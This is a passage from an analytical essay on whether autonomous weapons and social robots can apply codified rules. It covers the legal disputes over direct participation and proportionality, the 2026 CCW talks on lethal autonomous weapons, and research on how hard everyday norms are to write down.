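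In 2009 the Red Cross published *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, which Nils Melzer wrote after several years of meetings with military and academic experts. In his account, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to harm one side's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction, if it causes that harm directly, and if the person means it to help one side against the other. Direct harm is generally harm caused in a single step, so planting a roadside bomb qualifies but assembling it in a workshop does not. Civilians who take part only occasionally regain their protection from attack after each act. Members of an armed group whose continuous role is to fight lose that protection for as long as they belong to the group.

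The Pentagon's manual is more permissive on each of these points. It counts assembling a bomb close to the time or place of its use as direct participation in hostilities. Under the manual, people who repeatedly join the fighting do not regain immunity between attacks, and members of a hostile armed group may be attacked whether or not they fight. Two states could therefore build robots that are identical except for which of these readings they follow.

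| Person the robot has identified | Robot with the Red Cross reading | Robot with the American reading |
|---|---|---|
| Man planting a bomb in a road | May attack | May attack |
| Man with no armed group, assembling bombs in a house beside that road | Must not attack | May attack |
| Man with no armed group who has planted five bombs, asleep at home | Must not attack | May attack |
| Armed group's cook, who never fights | Must not attack | May attack |

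Both robots could have a constraint with the same logical form, which blocks an attack if the target is a civilian who is not taking a direct part in hostilities. The full description, in the words of the treaty, could also match. The disagreement would be in the evidence generator's test for whether to assert that someone is taking a direct part. An inspector who compared only the two lists of rules would not find it.

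Neither reading has the force of a treaty. The Red Cross describes its guidance as its own view, and some of the experts it consulted asked it to leave their names out. Arkin would avoid much of the problem by limiting his robots to open war between states, where most fighters wear uniforms. But in Ukraine, which is such a war, civilians have used a government phone service to report the positions of Russian troops. States could reasonably disagree about whether a shopkeeper who sends in one photograph of a tank has become a lawful target.

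### Agreement beyond governments

Arkin's premise concerns cultures as well as states, and a government can sign a treaty that its people have never heard of. *People on War* (1999), a Red Cross study for the fiftieth anniversary of the Geneva Conventions, surveyed more than 12,000 people in twelve places that had been through war, including Afghanistan, Bosnia, Colombia, Lebanon, Nigeria and Somalia. When asked how fighters should treat civilians while weakening an enemy, 64 per cent said that fighters must attack only other combatants and leave civilians alone. Another 29 per cent said that fighters should avoid civilians as much as possible, and hardly anyone was willing to treat combatants and civilians alike.

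This is strong support for distinction, but the majority's answer is stricter than the law, which permits attacks that will foreseeably kill some bystanders. The minority's answer is closer to what the law requires of armies. A robot that followed the law perfectly might still do things that most of these respondents would condemn.

For a new edition of its survey in 2016, the Red Cross questioned about 17,000 people in sixteen countries. Ten were affected by armed conflict, and the others were Switzerland and the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. One question described an attack on enemy fighters in a populated village or town, in the knowledge that many civilians would die. In the countries affected by conflict, 78 per cent called this wrong, compared with 50 per cent in the other six. This suggests that people who expect to be near the target judge what is "excessive"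 under the proportionality rule differently from people whose governments are more likely to be firing. Across all sixteen countries, 48 per cent said that a captured fighter could not be tortured for information, down from 66 per cent in 1999, although the mix of countries had changed. *Millennials on War* (2020), a later edition, found that more than a third of young adults accepted torture in some circumstances. The ban on torture is among the least disputed rules in international law, so states can firmly agree on a rule that has much weaker support among their citizens.

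Scholars have looked for older roots of the same rules. In *The Islamic Law of War* (2011), Ahmed Al-Dawoody describes how Muslim jurists developed law on whom an army may attack and with what weapons. A famous early source is the instructions that Abu Bakr, the first caliph, is said to have given his troops, which forbade killing women, children and the old, cutting down fruit trees and disturbing monks. Jurists later debated hard cases, such as whether an army may use catapults against a fortress with women and children inside. The collateral damage estimator is meant to address the same kind of question.

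Surya Subedi's *The Concept in Hinduism of "Just War"* (2003) makes a similar case for ancient India. The Laws of Manu forbid poisoned and barbed weapons and attacks on anyone who is asleep, disarmed or only watching. In the *Mahabharata*, the two armies agree on rules before the battle, and then both break them. In China, the ancient manual *The Methods of the Sima* requires soldiers to return the old and the young unharmed, to leave adults alone unless they fight, and to give wounded enemies medical care. *Chinese Just War Ethics* (2015), edited by Ping-cheung Lo and Sumner Twiss, collects studies of this and other texts. Chinese writers also disagreed about restraint in war. Duke Xiang of Song lost a battle in 638 BC because he refused to attack an enemy still crossing a river, and some later writers praised him as a model of propriety while others mocked him as a fool.

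Buddhist texts fit the pattern less well. Andrew Bartles-Smith and colleagues, in *Reducing Suffering During Conflict* (2021), find that Buddhism contributes mainly through its attention to a soldier's intentions and the mental discipline that keeps a person from acting out of anger, and less through lists of permitted targets. That would be useful to a human army, but it gives a programmer little to encode.

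These studies make it hard to dismiss the law of armed conflict as a purely Western invention, since several traditions independently told soldiers to spare people who were not fighting. However, modern readers choose which passages to compare. Classical Islamic jurists also allowed armies to enslave captives, as did much of the ancient and medieval world. The traditions share a few principles with the treaties, but they have no common standard for how much incidental harm is too much.

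### The text of September 2026

All of this law predates autonomous weapons. For more than a decade, states have discussed whether to add to it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The CCW works by consensus, so a single party can block a decision. At its 2021 review conference, most governments wanted to negotiate binding rules, but Russia, the United States, India and Israel were primarily responsible for blocking the negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021).

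In 2023 the parties gave a group of governmental experts a more limited task, to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 parties had agreed on the basic elements for defining lethal autonomous weapons and their use.

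Agreeing on a definition was an achievement, since the group had failed to do so for years. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered any weapon system that can find, choose and attack a target by itself. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained shortly before the final version was adopted that a system counts because of what it can do, whatever its designers intended it for. Arkin's drone, which chooses which enemy convoy to attack, clearly falls within the definition. A weapon that could attack only one formation that officers had chosen beforehand would seem to fall outside it.

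The United Nations produces these transcripts with speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so they are more reliable for the substance of a statement than for its exact words. Together with the December draft, the transcripts show what the group gave up to reach consensus.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Effects that the user cannot anticipate and limit | Use of the weapon prohibited | No such prohibition |
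| Making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States "shall refrain" | No such paragraph |
| A weapon that changes its own mission | States should ensure that it cannot do so significantly without human intervention | No such requirement |
| Legal review after major modifications | States should carry it out | No such requirement |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure due regard for them | No reference |
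| Responsibility | People remain accountable and cannot transfer this to machines | Kept |

The paragraph on manufacture and transfer failed over the choice between "shall" and "should". In the session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it is the language of treaties, but that "should" might have weakened states' existing duties by making them sound optional. He saw no acceptable wording, so he took the sentence out and suggested that future negotiators might return to it. Portugal's delegate reminded the room that they were "not codifying or developing new international law".

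The final text omits "predictability", "reliability" and "traceability", three words that an engineer would probably have wanted. When the delegates reviewed the result the following week, in the meeting transcribed as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that these ideas had been in every earlier version, but the December draft contains none of the three words. Ireland gave a more precise account, saying that the chair's text of 5 June 2026 recognised the need for all three and that the group dropped them in its final deliberations.

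The delegates did not even agree on what was in the report they had adopted. France found "clear prohibitions" in it, and Spain was pleased that it separated weapons to be banned from weapons to be regulated. Brazil thought the language on prohibitions had been diluted, and Cuba regretted that the two-part approach that Spain had welcomed was missing. All four governments had joined the consensus on the text, which was only a few days old.

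According to a blog post from the Lieber Institute, the law of war centre at the West Point military academy, the report does little more than repeat existing law. That is still of some use to Arkin, because it means that 128 states, including the main military powers, have reaffirmed that existing law applies to machines that choose their own targets, and have accepted that complying with it requires control and human judgement. They did not agree on how to turn those principles into engineering requirements. The Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, because the people who develop and use these weapons need operational guidance and the report mostly restates general rules.

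### What "must" means to Turkey

Turkey's statement before the adoption shows how a state can be willing to join a consensus without accepting new legal obligations. Turkey, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I, was ready to join on the understanding that "must", which appears in at least six paragraphs, reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state is already bound. It added that accepting these paragraphs did not mean acknowledging them as settled custom. Turkey regards the document as a technical reference that creates no new duties and should not serve as a step towards a binding treaty.

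This reservation rules out both of the usual ways an agreed sentence might come to bind a state that had not signed a treaty containing it. Turkey is not bound by the Protocol, even if a paragraph restates one of its rules. If someone argues that the agreement of 128 states shows the rule is now custom, Turkey has already denied that its consent is evidence of that. Turkey also specified that "control and human judgement" does not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

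Earlier that week, the chair had already amended several paragraphs to reflect states' different obligations. The same sentences therefore have different legal content for different states, so a programmer would still have to ask which state the robot belonged to.

### Two more years of talks

The experts' report went to the CCW's review conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. By then the number of governments ready to negotiate had grown quickly. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 70 in August. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reported 76 in early September, including 70 CCW parties, or about 55 per cent of the convention's members. During the conference, more than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty, according to the coalition's count as reported by A News.

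Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Norway had argued in September for moving to negotiations. Austria feared that many different national interpretations would undermine the law, which is much the same problem as two robots reading "direct part" differently. Norway conceded that the report had clear shortcomings but thought negotiators could settle the open points during the talks. Most of these states wanted a new protocol to the CCW that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

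The Red Cross wanted the protocol to go further than the experts had. Its August working paper, ICRC (2026), recommended banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Such a rule would make a programmer's task much easier, because the robot would never have to decide whether a man with a spade was planting a bomb. It would be barred from attacking him either way. The rule would also exclude missions that Arkin had in mind, such as countering a sniper.

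Russia held that existing law already applies in full and said it had heard no convincing argument for adding to it. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war, which is close to Arkin's own hope for such machines, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes. The United States viewed the September report more favourably and asked for several more years of detailed work on how existing rules apply, with states voluntarily exchanging information about their practice. India also wanted more time and warned against stigmatising new technology.

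The conference gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to continue developing an instrument on how the law applies to autonomous weapons, and to recommend its legal form in 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS. RTS named the United States and Russia as opponents of binding rules, and other news reports added Israel.

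Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and pointed out that a binding treaty, which the Secretary-General had wanted concluded by the end of 2026, was still possible. In a statement quoted by A News, the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. It reminded governments that 163 states had backed a resolution in October calling for negotiations on an instrument, in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. Those states make up about 84 per cent of the UN's members. The committee votes by majority and its resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would, so opponents had less to lose there than in the CCW.

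Given the gap between the two forums, treaty supporters can either stay in the CCW, where the main military powers take part and can hold back the text, or negotiate elsewhere, as other states did for the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. In September, Singapore's delegate argued against leaving, saying that a binding treaty would hardly be effective if the states most able to develop and operate these weapons did not join. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of both the landmine and the cluster munitions treaties. But those treaties gave their members precise bans that negotiation by consensus would probably never have produced. If a treaty on autonomous weapons is negotiated the same way, programmers will have a more explicit text to work from, but it will not apply to many of the robots in use.

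## Can a machine apply the agreed rules without human judgement?

States that accept a rule of war expect officers to interpret it. Arkin's second premise is that the rules are explicit enough to need little interpretation, and his fourth is that a machine can do whatever interpretation remains. Both premises hold much better for some rules than for others.

### From hospitals to "excessive" harm

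The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the difficulty with the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubtful cases, which whoever applies the rule has to decide. He called this open texture. Every rule has some open texture, but rules in the law of armed conflict vary a great deal in how much they have.

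| Rule | What the machine has to establish | What takes judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Do not use blinding laser weapons | Which weapon it carries | Almost nothing |
| Do not attack a hospital | Where the hospital is and how far the blast reaches | Whether the hospital has lost its protection |
| Do not attack civilians | Who belongs to the enemy's forces or is fighting | Whether someone's behaviour amounts to taking part |
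| Do not attack anyone who has surrendered | Whether a person has shown a clear intention to surrender | What a gesture means and whether it is genuine |
| Take all feasible precautions | Which other weapons, times and angles are available | How much delay or risk is reasonable |
| Do not cause excessive civilian harm | The expected harm and the expected advantage | How much advantage justifies a given harm |

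A programmer could code most of the hospital rule with a map. The software would hold the coordinates of every known hospital, draw a circle around each one as wide as the blast, and block any attack inside it. Human crews sometimes attack hospitals by mistake. In October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, because its crew mistook the building for one that the Taliban had seized. The hospital was on the American no-strike list, so a program that checked every shot against the list would have prevented the attack if the list had been loaded. The U.S. military's investigation found that the gunship had taken off in a hurry without it.

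Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, a civilian hospital loses its protection from attack if people use it to commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian duties. The attacker must still give a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and may attack only if the other side ignores it. Firing a machine gun from the roof is a harmful act, but treating wounded soldiers or storing the rifles that staff have taken from them is not. If an attacker suspects that officers are meeting in the basement, or that the army is using the hospital's radio mast, someone has to decide what is going on, whether it falls outside the hospital's duties, and whether six hours is long enough to move patients out of intensive care. Even if the hospital has lost its protection, the attacker has to weigh the expected harm to the patients.

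The programmer can avoid all these questions by forbidding attacks on hospitals without exception. This rule is stricter than the law, and it would leave an army at a disadvantage whenever someone put a machine gun on a hospital roof. But the machine can apply it without judgement, because the more protective answer is easy to define. That answer is much harder to define for people, since the machine first has to work out who they are.

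### Telling a civilian from a combatant

Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield is the best-known critic of Arkin's project among roboticists. He argues in *Killing Made Easy* that an instruction such as "if civilian, do not shoot" would be fine if the computer had a precise definition of "civilian". The law does not provide one. Additional Protocol I defines civilians negatively, as people who do not belong to any of several categories of combatant.

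A program can apply a negative definition of civilians by treating everyone as a civilian unless it has evidence that they are a combatant. This default matches the Protocol's instruction to treat doubtful cases as civilians. Identifying combatants is harder. They include members of the armed forces, militias that have a responsible commander and carry their arms openly, and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. These categories depend on membership, command and intention. A camera can detect a rifle, but the person holding it may be a farmer guarding his goats or, in one of Sharkey's examples, a child whom fighters have forced to carry an empty gun.

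In the early 2010s, Sharkey thought a robot's sensors could distinguish a human being from other objects but do little more. He imagined a robot shooting a little girl because she pointed her ice cream at it. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, and current systems would be much less likely to make that mistake. His other examples remain more relevant. Insurgents burying their dead look like a group of fighters, and they are, but an observer has to understand what they are doing to see why someone might hold fire.

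An object's legal status may also change while its appearance stays the same. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops and then returns to ordinary use. The bus is a lawful target while it carries the soldiers but not afterwards, though it may look the same from above. The ICRC would therefore let autonomous weapons attack only objects that are military by nature, whose status is much less likely to have changed by the time the weapon strikes.

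Sharkey accepts that in a conventional war, with clearly marked uniforms, the problems might not be much worse than those of ordinary bombardment. An example with invented figures shows how much the setting matters. Suppose a program correctly flags 95 per cent of fighters and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilians. On a front line where 950 of every 1,000 people are fighters, it flags about 902 fighters and one civilian. In a town where only 20 of every 1,000 people are fighters, it flags 19 fighters and about 20 civilians. A robot that attacked everyone flagged in the town would kill more civilians than fighters. This supports Arkin's decision to keep his robots out of counter-insurgency.

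However, a uniform does not show whether a soldier may still be attacked. Additional Protocol I protects enemy soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, and those too badly wounded to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. It does not list the gestures that count as surrender, and soldiers may raise their hands, drop their weapons, wave a shirt or stop moving.

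In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved in surrender to a small drone from an American battleship, but a human crew was watching its video and understood them. Since 2022, Ukraine has published instructions telling Russian soldiers how to surrender to a drone. Such instructions turn part of a rule that needs interpretation into something a program could check. But the law also protects a soldier who has never read them and signals surrender in some other way. Some soldiers also fake surrender in order to attack, which the law forbids, so a machine that accepted every raised hand would be easy to ambush.

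Injury is even harder to recognise, because a wounded soldier may not be able to signal at all. A man lying beside a rifle may be unconscious, taking cover or preparing to shoot. If he is wounded but still firing, he is a lawful target. The ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using autonomous weapons against people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on wounded and surrendering soldiers.

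### Weighing deaths against military advantage

A robot that identified everyone correctly would still have to judge proportionality, which means weighing civilian deaths against military advantage. Deaths can be counted, but military advantage may consist of time, ground, destroyed equipment or confusion among the enemy's commanders, and there is no agreed rate for converting any of these into deaths. Sharkey writes that the treaty's wording on "excessive" harm "is not a specification", because there is no metric for the comparison, in law or elsewhere.

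Suppose that an enemy armoured brigade will cross a bridge tonight. Destroying the bridge would delay it by 12 hours and would probably kill five civilians in the houses next to it. Two officers accept these figures and agree on the law. To compare the two sides, each decides how many hours of delay would justify one expected death and approves the strike only if

A ≥ k × D

where A is the delay in hours, D is the expected number of civilian deaths and k is the officer's rate of exchange.

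One officer sets k at 2, so five deaths require a delay of at least 10 hours, and she approves the strike. She gives a lot of weight to the soldiers on her own side of the river, who need the night to dig in. Her colleague sets k at 3 because he thinks soldiers should accept more risk than families asleep in their homes. He would need a delay of 15 hours, so he refuses. Serious lawyers and philosophers defend both views, and the Protocol does not establish which is correct.

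A computer could apply either rate instantly. It could also account for uncertainty. If there were only a 70 per cent chance that the brigade would use this bridge, the expected delay would be 8.4 hours, and both officers would refuse. The numbers are harder to obtain. Sharkey points out that the probability depends on informants, on everyone who passed on their information, and on whether any of them lied. He cites Seymour Hersh's report of a CIA strike in Afghanistan on a man whom the drone's operators had mistaken for Osama bin Laden. The strike killed three people, who according to later reports were local men looking for scrap metal. Better intelligence would make the numbers more reliable, but it would not determine whether k should be 2 or 3.

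Lawyers recognised this long before anyone tried to program the rule. In 2000, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal in The Hague asked what values to assign to military advantage and civilian harm, over what period and area to measure them, and how much danger to their own troops commanders must accept to spare civilians. It had no general answers. It doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would assign the same values, or that commanders from different military traditions would always agree in close cases. It relied on the judgement of a "reasonable military commander".

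This standard would work best if reasonable commanders tended to reach similar conclusions. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Daniel Statman, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues asked military experts and academic experts in the law and ethics of war to judge the proportionality of hypothetical attacks. The answers differed so much that the researchers doubted whether the proportionality principle reliably protects civilians. Commanders in a real operation may agree more often, because they have more information and can consult lawyers and colleagues. Even so, the result counts against Arkin's second premise, because people who know the rule well do not seem to share a threshold that a programmer could copy.

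The disagreement also weakens Sharkey's case somewhat. He calls proportionality calculations impossible, but acknowledges that commanders must make them almost daily and that their measure is ultimately subjective. If so, a robot whose threshold lay within the range of expert opinion would arguably be no worse than many commanders, and it would at least treat similar cases alike. But the designers could not test whether the threshold was correct, and a poorly chosen one would affect every robot running the software.

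### Arkin's answer: compare robots with soldiers

Arkin's system avoids part of this problem. A person sets the level of military necessity, as in the governor's table, and the robot works only on the narrow missions for which its designers chose the rules, so it never has to judge what the bridge is worth to the campaign. But in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy* he lists target recognition among the "daunting problems" that remain.

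He also relies heavily on the robot refusing to fire. A soldier who sees a figure in a doorway may shoot because waiting could be fatal. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so its commander can order it to hold fire while the target's identity is uncertain and move closer for a better look, even if the machine is lost. This also affects the duty to take feasible precautions, because some checks too dangerous for a soldier are feasible for a robot. The United Kingdom joined Additional Protocol I on the understanding that the presumption of civilian status does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops, but that consideration carries much less weight if no troops are nearby.

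Above all, Arkin thinks critics hold robots to the wrong standard, and that a robot need only behave better than human soldiers. His main evidence about how soldiers behave is the Surgeon General's 2006 survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq.

| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that troops should treat noncombatants with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
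| Agreed that they would report a comrade for needlessly damaging or destroying private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond, despite training | 28% | 31% |

About a tenth of the troops admitted mistreatment, which included needlessly hitting or kicking noncombatants. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or obtain important information. Just under 10 per cent said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish a mission. Anger, heavy combat and signs of a mental health problem were each associated with nearly double the rate of mistreatment.

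Arkin argues that a robot could avoid several of the causes. It would not seek revenge for a dead friend. It could also avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into what they already expect. He cites the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after its crew took it for an attacking aircraft. A robot working alongside soldiers could also record what they did and report violations. This might matter a lot, since many of the troops surveyed would not commit to reporting a comrade who had killed an innocent person.

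Sharkey concludes from the same survey that the money should go to better ethical training and closer monitoring of the troops instead. He replies that robots lack sympathy and remorse as well as anger. He also objects to calling the software a conscience, because armies could use the idea to calm the public or to shift blame from commanders to machines. He is closer to his opponent on a practical point, since he thinks that adding safety constraints to armed robots could reduce civilian casualties and would be the real value of the work.

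Some of Sharkey's criticism concerns competence rather than feeling. He argues that rules need interpretation and that designers cannot anticipate all the situations that can arise among civilians. If an enemy put weapons on the roof of a school, a robot might attack with high confidence. Holding fire when uncertain works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, which is least likely in situations unlike those its designers tested.

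The survey cannot settle the question because it measured soldiers' attitudes and misconduct, not how well they recognise a surrender or weigh civilian harm. Robots seem most likely to fail at these tasks. Testing Arkin's comparison would require counting the unlawful attacks by soldiers and robots on similar missions. The robots would probably commit fewer assaults on prisoners, but they could mistake identities more or less often than soldiers do. They also would not restrain a commander who had assigned a worthless target the highest level of necessity.

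### What is known from the battlefield

Evidence from recent wars does not yet allow that comparison. Human Rights Watch wrote in September 2026 of growing reports that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported in November that, according to activists, armed drones able to strike targets independently had been used in some instances but not widely. Neither account includes figures on mistaken identity.

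Researchers know more about systems that automate part of an attack. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported that autonomous navigation raised Ukrainian drones' rate of successful engagements from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, largely because the drones no longer depended on constant manual control and a stable radio link. These rates measure how often the drones reached their targets, not whether the targets were lawful, which in most cases an operator had already decided.

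In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers parked at air bases. Ukraine's security service said that some of the drones lost their signal and used artificial intelligence to complete their missions along planned routes. The targets suited a machine about as well as any in war, since a strategic bomber is large, has a distinctive shape and is military by nature.

Image recognition can become much less accurate in bad weather, even for military vehicles. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that soldiers in the U.S. Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks 84 per cent of the time, while Maven, the American military's image-analysis system, was correct about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. Newer systems are probably more accurate, perhaps much more. They would still have to work well in smoke, at night and against camouflage, and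 recognising that a tank's crew wants to surrender is much harder than identifying the tank.

### Whom the law binds

Even a perfectly accurate machine would not satisfy Arkin's fourth premise if applying the law means carrying out a legal duty. According to the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the law "imposes obligations on States, parties to armed conflict and individuals, not on machines". Drinkall gave the same reason for saying that a language model can neither obey nor break the law.

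It is unclear whether this sentence survived in the report of 4 September 2026. Neither the main changes that the chair listed on 3 September, in the UN transcript, nor Human Rights Watch's summary of what the final version cut included its removal. But neither list was exhaustive, and delegates continued to negotiate after the chair had spoken. The experts kept the related principle that people cannot transfer their responsibility to machines. In the same week's debates, the British delegate said that "the legal agent to whom the law is addressed" has to make the legal judgements and put them into effect through measures of control.

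Article 57 of Additional Protocol I already places the duty to verify targets and avoid excessive harm on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". If an officer has a landmine laid in a playground, only the officer can be in breach of this duty. Likewise, a robot cannot comply with the law itself; it can only make compliance easier or harder for the people who launch it. The governor is therefore best understood as a precaution that a commander takes, like using a better map or a more accurate bomb.

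Human judgement does not require a person to approve every shot. In the September debates, transcribed by the United Nations, the Red Cross said that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. Singapore gave the example of an air defence system facing threats that arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Israel argued that people can exercise judgement when they design a system, set its operating limits, plan its mission and decide to activate it. Bangladesh warned that human involvement must not become "merely remote or procedural".

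These positions leave open how far in advance a person can make the judgement. A commander who sends a drone against a known radar station in the desert can estimate the harm before launch. If the drone spends six hours looking for convoys, the commander does not know which convoy it will find or who will be driving beside it. The judgement about proportionality then has to cover many possible attacks, and it becomes less informative as the area, the time and the variety of targets grow. This is a better argument for limiting autonomous missions than a general claim that machines cannot follow rules, and it also supports Arkin's own preference for narrow missions.

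The governor could still hinder compliance if officers trusted it too much. A commander might approve a doubtful mission, expecting the software to catch any mistake. Under the December draft, states should reduce this tendency, known as automation bias, as far as possible and make sure that commanders and operators understand what a weapon can and cannot do.

Keeping people responsible for a machine's actions does not guarantee that anyone will be guilty of a crime when something goes wrong. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if someone launches it intentionally, knowing that the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. If a well-tested drone unexpectedly mistakes a wedding for a convoy, its state may be responsible for the deaths, but the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer would not be guilty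 of this crime because none of them had that knowledge. The chair of the CCW talks said in a Reuters report, published by ThePrint in March 2026, that some people want new rules to close supposed gaps of this kind.

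## Why are everyday norms harder to write down than military rules?

The programmer of a home robot usually has no written rules to work from, whereas the programmer of a military robot can at least start from a treaty, even if words in it such as "excessive" need interpretation. Everyday norms also differ between countries, but the lack of written rules would be a problem even in a small town where everyone had grown up together.

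### Nobody issues them

Suppose people in a town expect bus passengers to give up their seats to someone on crutches, though no council ever decided this. The norm has no official wording, and no office can rule on whether it covers a tired child. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. The demand separates norms, such as queuing for coffee, from habits, such as putting milk in it, which people don't insist that others share.

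Under this definition, a norm exists only because of what the townspeople do and expect, so a programmer has to study the people. The definition sets no minimum for how many of them must follow the norm or expect others to. If two-thirds of passengers give up their seats and half would frown at someone who didn't, reasonable observers could disagree about whether the town has the norm.

The IEEE, an international engineering association, draws the same contrast with law in *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019), its guidance for designers. It says laws are "publicly documented and therefore easy to identify", whereas social and moral norms appear in behaviour, language, customs, symbols and objects. The IEEE tells designers to start by identifying the norms of the particular community that will use the machine, and warns that these vary even within one nursing home. Norms also change without notice,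 as happened when people began to use mobile phones in public. The relevant chapter cites Malle's papers, so it does not independently support his account. A law that is easy to find can still be hard to apply, as the dispute over taking a "direct part" in hostilities shows.

### People rarely state them

The townspeople learned most of their norms by watching each other. Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe four kinds of evidence that a newcomer could use, all of which leave gaps: explicit instructions, other people's behaviour, the consequences of that behaviour, and approval or disapproval.

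Everyday norms are rarely posted on signs, and people may state them aloud even less often. Watching people shows what they do but not why. On a hot day at the beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line follows a norm. A careful observer might work this out from the consequences, because waiting is an inconvenience and eating ice cream is not.

Prohibitions are harder to observe because there is usually nothing to see when everyone obeys them. A robot could spend a year in the town library without hearing anyone sing and still not know whether singing was forbidden or nobody had wanted to. It could learn the rule from someone's disapproval, but only after somebody sang. People also seldom praise ordinary good behaviour, so a very well-behaved town might be one of the hardest places to learn the rules, because residents rarely have reason to mention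 them.

### There are very many, and the setting selects among them

In *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (Robohub, 2015), Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, speculates that people know more social and moral norms than words in their own language. Nobody has counted, but he suggests picking ten random words from a dictionary and listing the norms that each brings to mind. "Spoon" might yield several about soup, sharing and noise. An adult knows tens of thousands of words, so if Malle is right, everyday norms far outnumber the 161 entries in the Red Cross list of customary rules for war.

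Only a few norms matter at any moment, and the setting determines which. *A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) gives the example of a voice assistant that usefully reports the weather each morning but lacks the norm of keeping quiet while its owner is asleep.

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, measured how strongly norms depend on the setting. They showed each of 80 online participants four pictures from a set of eight, including a library, a beach, a boardroom, a restaurant and a cave. For each picture, participants had up to 60 seconds to type whatever came to mind. Some listed what one is "supposed to do here", and the rest listed what one is "not allowed to do here". Two assistants then grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read a book".

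Agreement was high for the most obvious norms and fell quickly after that. On average, 77 per cent of participants gave the most common instruction for a scene, but only about a fifth gave the tenth most common. People agreed less about prohibitions. The ten most common answers for each scene came to 80 instructions and 80 prohibitions in all. Seventy of the instructions (87.5 per cent) and 37 of the prohibitions (46 per cent) appeared in only one scene.

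In a second study, 100 people saw a scene together with 14 candidate norms, half taken from the earlier answers for that scene and half from other scenes. More than 90 per cent accepted the instructions from the same scene, and about half accepted those from other scenes. The gap was much smaller for prohibitions, where average acceptance was always between 70 and 82 per cent.

People recognise many norms that they do not think to mention, which is a serious obstacle to codification. A programmer who asked the townspeople for their rules would get a short list with large gaps, and would discover the gaps when the robot did something wrong. Showing people candidate rules works better, but somebody has to think of them first.

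The figures for context probably exaggerate the problem, because they come from scenes as different as a cave and a boardroom. The researchers would surely have found more overlap between a kitchen and a dining room. The samples were also small. If the groups in the first study were equal in size, about 20 people answered each question about each scene. Still, the difference between instructions and prohibitions is large. "Don't hit anyone" applies almost everywhere, but knowing what to do in a library is of little help on a beach.

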